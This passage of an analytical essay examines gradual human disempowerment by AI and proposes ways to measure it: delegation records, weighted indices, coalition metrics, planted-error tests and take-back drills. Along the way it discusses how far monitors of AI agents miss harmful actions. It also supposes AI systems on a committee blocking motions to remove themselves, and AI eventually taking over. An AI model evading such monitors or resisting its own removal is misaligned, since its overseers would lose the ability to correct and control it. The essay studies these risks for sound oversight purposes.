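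The arithmetic is manageable, but the tax would be hard to pass and collect. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect highly concentrated ownership to bring a worrisome concentration of political and military power. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, quotes their view that a global progressive tax on capital is "essentially the only way to prevent inequality from growing extreme". Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Dos Capital* that this assumes a working human government whose taxes actually get paid. In the made-up country, nine tenths of the people would have to get the other tenth to pay that tax after losing the ability to strike.

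In the comments on Davidson's post, Kulveit argued that property rights feel secure in Britain or America only because the state enforces them, so people who live on investments depend on the state even more. Davidson replied that everything already depends on the state. Another commenter pointed out that someone who loses her savings can go back to work, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. Davidson suggests that the state give everyone a sum from AI taxes and require them to invest it and spend only the returns. People would then not have to rely on a new payment every year, although a later government could still seize the investments.

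Kulveit also doubted that people who own or rule in name keep real power. He gave the example of Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. In the thirteenth century the king had a say in what its forerunners collected and could spend the money, but today's king has almost no say. A commenter objected that kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew this. That history looks more like a takeover than a gradual loss.

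The English aristocracy is a better example. In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, David Duvenaud, another of the paper's authors, observed that aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Matthew Barnett had already used this example in a reply to *Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that a group's relative decline need not be bad. But the aristocrats were overtaken by other people, and their children could take jobs in the new economy. If AI did all the work better and more cheaply, people would not have that option.

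The sharpest disagreement concerns the few dozen people who lead the most powerful governments and AI companies. Davidson asked why they would let themselves lose power if truthful AI advisers could warn them. Kulveit answered that such people often serve their institutions more than they direct them, and that a government's AI would serve the government rather than its head. One of Kulveit's co-authors thought leaders might knowingly accept a bargain in which they are rich and powerful for a century and their AI then takes over. Neither side has much evidence. Even if Davidson is right about the leaders, he more or less grants that his argument offers little reassurance to people outside this group, such as nurses or ordinary taxpayers.

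He also questions whether handing over decisions is bad at all, since an aligned AI system might make better ones. Collins (2026) is similarly torn in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*. He wants people to use statistical prediction, which research since the 1950s has found beats human judgement in some fields, but he also thinks competition could push people out of decisions altogether. Even if AI made better decisions, people would lose control if they could no longer change its goals.

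### If adoption is slow

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that any of this will happen soon. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful applications and adopting them, each of which happens at its own pace. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades. In the meantime, they expect people and organisations to stay mainly in control, and controlling AI to become a growing part of many jobs. In his slides on the paper, Narayanan describes a "big gap between models and products", so a model's test scores may be a poor guide to whether a business can use it.

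The software company that He and colleagues studied is a small-scale counterexample, because AI was writing most of its code within about a year of its executive's order. But software firms adopt software unusually easily, and hospitals or courts may take much longer.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that a transformation can be slow and still unlike anything before it. That seems right, and Kulveit and colleagues were already describing a gradual process. If people's share of the organisation's output fell steadily from 60 to 5 percent over 40 years, it would drop below the 24 percent threshold after about 26 years. The staff would still lose their influence, but slow adoption would give them those 26 years to use it.

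If people lose influence gradually, how they use the time matters a great deal. Davidson thinks people can deal with gradual problems as they appear, when they will understand them better. *Position* urges governments to pass AI taxes early, before they lose the incentive to look after citizens. The strike example also favours acting early, since staff who demand a permanent seat on the board can back the demand with a threat at 60 percent but not at 5 percent. The public seems to want action too. According to research reviewed in *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of the politics of AI and work in 33 parliaments, people want more than compensation for lost jobs, and some want governments to regulate AI, slow it down or protect existing work.

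### Participation as a feedback loop

Strikes, boycotts and votes help correct an institution when it moves away from what people want. In Meadows's terms, this participation is an error-correcting feedback loop, which is one of her twelve leverage points. But she ranked such loops eighth, below information flows, rules and goals. By her ranking, workers lose less leverage when they can no longer strike than when they can no longer write the rules.

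A small change to the staffing model suggests that this can be badly wrong. In that model the speed of correction had no effect on where the department ended up, because nothing kept pushing it off course. Suppose instead that competition moves a company's policies 6 points further from what its staff want at every step, while the staff close a share k of the existing gap:

next gap = gap + 6 − k × gap

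The gap stops changing when k × gap equals 6, so it settles at 6/k. If k equals the staff's share of output, the gap settles at 10 when they produce 60 percent and at 120 when they produce 5 percent. After their share falls from 60 to 5 percent, the gap widens slowly, from 10 to only about 35 in the first five steps. The company ends up twelve times as far from what its staff want, although the rules are unchanged, the same people hold every position and AI has no seat on the board.

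Meadows partly allowed for this. Her full description of the eighth item is the strength of such loops relative to the impacts they have to correct, and competition is a continuous impact. Goals still matter in the model. If the board adopted the staff's goals and could resist its competitors, the push of 6 points would disappear and the gap would slowly close even at k = 0.05, but the staff would then depend on the board's goodwill.

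In a hypothetical office where AI does the routine work, the managers may have as much control as ever, but their staff no longer have a way to make them listen.

### When nobody gains the control that people lose

The people at the top benefit from their staff's weakness, at least at first. In other cases, AI disrupts something people rely on, and they lose control without anyone else gaining it. Chin and colleagues describe one such case, in which a court is overwhelmed by fake evidence.

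Suppose 400 residents write to a city council each month about real problems, and its staff have time to read 500 letters. Then AI makes letters almost free to produce, and 20,000 arrive each month, including the 400. If the staff read 500 at random, they will see about ten of those 400. The residents have lost a way to be heard, so the councillors are less able to find out what is going wrong in their city. This can happen without any AI system deciding anything for the council, and the people sending the extra letters may have no interest in running it.

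In Chin and colleagues' terms, the council no longer has enough capacity to cope with its surroundings. It could hire more readers, or accept letters only from people who prove they live in the city. The cheapest remedy would probably be an AI system that picks out the letters worth reading. The council would then have given an AI a leverage position to cope with a problem that arose when no AI held one.

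## Measuring control by the positions delegated to AI

The council's letter-sorting system does one clerk's job, so it would add little to a count of AI use. A delegation record would list it separately because it decides which residents the councillors hear from. The council is hypothetical, so testing whether such a record would work in practice requires real cases. AI research is a good place to start because companies that develop AI publish unusually detailed figures about how much of their own work AI does.

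### Counting the work in AI research

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that the company merged in May 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September, reports that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, and was not fully autonomous in any part of it. The two percentages cover different months and different kinds of work, so the difference between them is meaningless. But someone who saw only the code figure would probably think AI had taken over much more of the research than it had.

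The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Suppose a change takes eight hours to write and two to review. If AI cuts the writing to 48 minutes, review takes up 71 percent of the 2.8-hour total. Even though AI writes all the code in this example, the reviewers determine how fast the work goes and, if they read what they approve, which changes are accepted.

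The 26 percent comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch itself lists more than sixty AI research tasks and rates how far AI can automate each one. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the scale starts at AL0, where AI plays no part. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads" by completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, no person is involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that an AL5 system would find the problem, decide what to do, develop and test a solution, and deploy it.

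In August, more than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, including at least 64 percent at AL3, where people still direct the work closely.

These levels are a better measure of control than lines of code, because they distinguish directing from supervising. But they don't measure how much leverage a task has. Tidying a dataset is at AL4 if Claude leads it, and so is choosing what the next model should be good at.

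IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

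The Remote Labor Index, in which human evaluators decide whether a client would accept an AI agent's freelance work, gives some idea of how large that risk could be. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that when researchers tried AI judges instead, the score for GPT-5.5 came out almost three times too high, and the score for Claude Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. The AI judges still ranked the models in the right order. If Anthropic's ratings have a similar flaw, the rise since February is more believable than the 26 percent figure. The comparison is loose, though, because the AI judges of freelance work struggled to operate professional software, whereas Anthropic's grader worked from written records.

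Surveying staff instead is difficult. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that a staff survey about AI use provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. METR's earlier research had found that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

Outsiders can test some of AI's abilities themselves. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI agents to discover a new training technique that worked as well as one from a recent paper the models had never seen. At best, the agents achieved 15 percent of that technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This early result comes from a single problem, but it suggests that AI can lead a quarter of a company's research tasks while still being far from completing a whole research project by itself.

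OpenAI said in September that people still set its research priorities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed by themselves rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 35 percent of those that involved launching them. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, 62 percent more than in September. That figure doesn't show who chose the research questions, or whether researchers gave the agents bigger questions or just more of them.

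The most useful figures for a delegation record concern a less prominent job, deciding which of the agents' work people look at. In August about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. An automated system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts of their work each week, and about 50 reached a person. Business Today reports that the system flags one or two transcripts per thousand. If so, people see roughly one transcript in one to two million through this channel.

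That may be sensible, since nobody could read them all. But the software that does this job shapes an information flow. The number that reached people could fall from 50 to 5 without changing either the 80 percent or the 26 percent figure.

### What a delegation record would contain

A delegation record has a line for each leverage position. Here are three lines for a made-up office in which AI selects what managers read and drafts their rules:

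| Position | Scope | AI's role | Overrides | Taking it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing which complaints managers read | 4,000 complaints a month, of which 40 go forward | Decides alone | Managers send back 2 of the 40 | Two trained readers, one week |
| Drafting staff rules | 300 staff | Writes the draft, which a manager signs | Managers change 3% of clauses | A specialist in employment law, three months |
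| Setting the year's goal | The whole office | Supplies forecasts | Directors reject half its suggestions | Not needed, because directors still decide |

The scope column distinguishes a system that sorts 40 complaints from one that sorts 4,000. Boudreaux, a researcher at RAND, suggests tracking how the scope of AI's authority changes, how often people override it and how much time they have to decide. He thinks the trends matter most, because each act of delegation may make sense on its own.

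The override rates in this table are easy to misread. The 5 percent in the first row leaves out the 3,960 complaints that managers never see. The 3 percent in the second row could mean that the drafts are good or that nobody reads them.

The record should also name the people who instruct each AI system and can change its instructions. Otherwise it would not show when control has moved from one group of people to another. *The AI Power Disparity Index*, a 2025 paper by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, proposes an index of such shifts. The index would track the power of groups such as technology companies and civil society, but not the power of algorithms themselves. The paper sets out the concept and does not include scores.

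### One number for two offices

A list of positions is hard to compare across many offices, so people will want to reduce it to a single number. The simplest way is to give each task a weight for its leverage:

index = total weight of the tasks AI does ÷ total weight of all tasks

Consider two offices with 100 tasks each.

| Type of task | Tasks in each office | AI does in office A | AI does in office B |
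|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work | 90 | 80 | 5 |
| Shaping information | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Writing rules | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Setting the goal | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The index depends heavily on the weights:

| Weights for routine, information, rules and goal | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 80% | 14% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 70% | 22% |
| 1, 10, 30, 100 | 25% | 42% |

The last two rows both rank the types of task in Meadows's order but give different results for which office has delegated more. So to compare the offices, we need to know how much more leverage one type of task has than another. If a rule task counts for three information tasks, as in the last row, office B overtakes office A once an information task counts for about 5.8 routine ones. No data yet show whether the right figure is above or below 5.8, and it probably differs between a newspaper and a warehouse.

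Changing the index can change the scores even if nothing changes in the offices. Raising the weight of the goal from 100 to 1,000 cuts office A's score from 25 to 7 percent and office B's from 42 to 11, because people hold the heaviest position in both. A company could therefore make itself look safer by giving a very large weight to the one position it had kept for people. Splitting every routine task into two also reverses the order of the offices under the weights in the last row, giving office A 39 percent and office B 34.

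The index also doesn't account for whether people can take a task back. If the managers of office B could start writing the rules again next Monday, a measure of lost control should arguably leave out those two tasks. Office B's score would then be 23 percent, slightly below office A's 25, assuming office A couldn't take back its routine work as easily.

Recalculating an index in this way is a simple form of *sensitivity analysis*, one of ten steps in the OECD handbook that Kim and colleagues follow. They also count it as a common mistake to measure power as a single number. They recommend designing their index with the Delphi method, in which experts give their views anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and then answer again. A panel could agree on weights for the two offices, but if the panellists had all learned the order from Meadows, they would only be repeating her judgement.

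It would be better to estimate the weights from data, but nobody seems to have collected what is needed. A researcher could keep delegation records for several hundred organisations and note how often people who announce a change achieve it within a year. If they fail much more often in organisations where AI drafts the rules than in those where it does only routine work, rule-drafting deserves a heavy weight. These organisations would also differ in other ways, so the best evidence would come from cases where one of them had to take a position back from AI for an unrelated reason, such as the AI supplier going bankrupt.

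### Counting who can win a vote

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions, and their approach doesn't require weights for tasks. A *decisive coalition* is a group whose agreement is enough to settle a collective choice. It is *minimal* if it would stop being decisive if any one member left. They propose three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

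In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten minimal coalitions.

| Who is in the minimal coalition | 5 people | 3 people, 2 AI systems | 2 people, 3 AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| People and AI systems | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| AI systems only | 0 | 0 | 1 |

On a five-member committee, the step to two AI systems changes more of the table than the step to three, even though AI systems can outvote the people only once they hold three seats. With two AI systems on the committee, the three people can decide without AI only if they all agree. If the two AI systems run on the same model and usually vote alike, they need to persuade only one person to win a vote.

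Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways in which AI reduces people's power over collective decisions. The table shows one of these, *AI enfranchisement*, in which AI systems gain decision-making power. Another, *human disenfranchisement*, leaves fewer people in decision-making roles. For example, if AI takes over the committee's preparatory work and the committee shrinks from five people to three, two people can settle a question that used to take three, even though no AI system has a vote.

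The remaining mechanism is agenda control. An AI system that selects the options, like the setter in Romer and Rosenthal's model, needs no vote, so it won't appear in any coalition. One way to include it is to ask which options each coalition can obtain. Suppose five people would like to move their office to a cheaper building, but their AI adviser lists only closing it and leaving it where it is. Any three of them can still choose between those two options, but even all five can't choose the move unless somebody thinks of it. To record this loss, an auditor has to know that moving was possible, which the committee doesn't know.

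In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. People might be unable to leave this state because of lost skills or the cost of removing AI, and Boudreaux adds that the AI systems would have to decide to give power back. The same problem arises in the committee if it votes on its own membership, because three AI systems can block any motion to remove one of them.

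Having only one minimal coalition doesn't by itself prove that people have lost control. A five-person board that requires unanimity has only one minimal coalition, the whole board, and every member has a veto. An auditor therefore needs to check who belongs to each minimal coalition as well as how many there are.

The metrics can also give odd results when applied directly to voting rules. If a motion needs five of the eight votes on the board of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, there are 56 minimal coalitions. The neural network SKAI is in 35 of them, the same number as the prime minister. This count describes the votes accurately, but it's a poor guide to who runs the fund. An auditor would first have to find out who has real authority. For the head of purchasing, who decides alone, finding that out is almost the whole task.

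Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider minimum levels of human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes decisions, such as military ones. A rule that every decisive coalition must include a person would allow up to two AI systems on a committee of five. But two AI systems and one person who always agreed with them could still decide everything.

### Does the measure track control?

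Counts of AI adoption mix uses that give people more power with uses that take it away. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests telling them apart by interviewing people who use AI in a particular job and finding out how well they can predict what it will do. Someone in charge of a powerful tool has little power if they don't know what its controls do. Similarly, an artist who can realise a particular vision has more power than one who prompts an image model and picks the best result.

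A survey at OpenAI illustrates the difficulty of measuring control by the positions delegated to AI. Researchers said what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its staff. People might give up that much for a tool that lets them do more of what they want, or for one they can't work without.

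A company can test whether people check AI decisions by planting errors and counting how many they catch. The head of purchasing's company could slip in 20 applications from suppliers with expired safety certificates. If she rejects 12, she has caught 60 percent, but with so few cases her true catch rate could easily be anywhere from 36 to 81 percent. If she also caught 60 percent of 100 planted applications, the range would narrow to about 50 to 70 percent. Before the factory ordered anything from the planted suppliers she approved, someone would have to remove them.

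Planted errors would help interpret figures like those from Anthropic's monitoring. The company says an online monitor checks every action its agents take before it happens. In August the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000. Suppose all of those were harmful. If the monitor catches nine in ten harmful actions, it missed about 2,400 others. If it catches half, it missed about 21,000. The block rate is the same in both cases, so it can't show how safe the agents are.

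A reply to the post on measuring disempowerment warns that planted errors mostly test for failures people expect. They don't show whether an organisation will act when a reviewer correctly reports a problem. Managers may ignore the report because they fear liability, or respond too slowly. The method also works best where someone makes many similar decisions. Nobody can plant 20 bad goals among the decisions of a board that sets one goal a year, so the method is weakest for the positions that matter most to the argument.

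Planted errors show whether people notice bad decisions. An organisation could run a take-back drill to find out whether they could make the decisions themselves. For one week a year, the manufacturer could switch off its AI system and have people assess the suppliers. If the office normally handles 50 applications a day, and staff manage 10 on Monday and 25 on Friday, the company learns how much ability it has lost and how quickly people can regain some of it. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which would mean keeping the necessary expertise.

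A week without AI is too short to show whether the company could keep working that way for a year while its competitors used AI. Staff who know the date can also prepare for it. If switching the system off is too dangerous, managers can test whether they can redirect it, for example by telling it to value reliability over price for a month and checking whether its choices change. There seems to be little published evidence from either kind of drill, so for now the last column of a delegation record would be mostly guesses.

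Outsiders would find it even harder to complete the record. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, notes that information about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to what its own risk-assessment teams have.

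Outside auditors who can see a company's evidence may not be able to publish it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that they depended on redacted evidence. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. A delegation record would need outside auditors who could at least confirm that a company's secret entries exist and say how confident they were in them.

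### What a government inventory leaves out

American federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, which could be a starting point for a delegation record. The Treasury's tool for identifying regulations to rescind makes a good test, because choosing which rules to repeal is a leverage position. Here is how far a description of the tool's purpose gets us:

| Question in the record | Answer |
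|---|---|
| Which position? | Choosing rules to repeal and drafting the documents |
| What scope? | Unknown, since it could cover ten regulations or ten thousand |
| What does AI do? | Suggests and drafts, but officials may also search for themselves |
| Who instructs it? | Presumably Treasury officials |
| How often do people override it? | Unknown |
| Could people take the work back? | Unknown |

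Agencies have to provide more detail about uses that could seriously affect people's rights or safety. But the public inventories mainly list what agencies use AI for. Their standard entries don't include how often people override the AI or how long it would take to resume the work by hand.

Counting the entries would also be misleading. If an agency replaced ten small document-formatting tools with one system that chose which rules to repeal, its inventory would shrink from ten entries to one.

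The same tool can serve different purposes. DOGE needed only ChatGPT and a short prompt to decide which humanities grants counted as DEI. An inventory might list that chatbot as a general writing assistant, or not list it at all. To find the position, someone would have to start from the cancelled grants and ask how officials chose them. Military and intelligence uses, some of which may involve a great deal of power, are largely exempt from the public inventories.

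### Indices that do not exist yet

In August 2025, David Duvenaud told Wiblin about the Gradual Disempowerment Index, an emerging project to track how much agency people are losing over time. Its aim at that stage was to work out how to measure the loss, and no scores seem to have been published since. In 2026, AHA Labs' *Protect Decisions that are Yours to Make* still said that science had no reliable way to measure or monitor gradual disempowerment.

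AHA Labs, a small research project, plans its own metric. It would group decisions by type, such as ranking or filtering, and by conditions that impair judgement, such as time pressure. For each combination, the project would run experiments to measure how often models make mistakes or encourage people to stop checking. It would then use conversation records and daily questionnaires to measure how often people give up control in real life. Multiplying the two rates gives an expected risk. In a made-up example, if a model wrongly rejects 10 percent of job applicants under time pressure and people accept 60 percent of those mistakes, 6 percent of applicants are wrongly rejected.

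The project plans to develop prototype monitoring tools in late 2026 and cover more situations from 2027. Even a finished metric of this kind would need weights to compare hiring decisions with, say, decisions about military targets. RAND is also developing "agency audits", which governments and companies could use to assess how each new model might affect human decision-making.

AHA Labs' definition of disempowerment includes cases where people make decisions entirely by themselves but those decisions no longer affect anything, as when a strike costs an employer almost nothing. A delegation record would miss this loss. To cover it, the record could also state, for each group of people, what would stop if they refused to work and how long their employer could manage without them.
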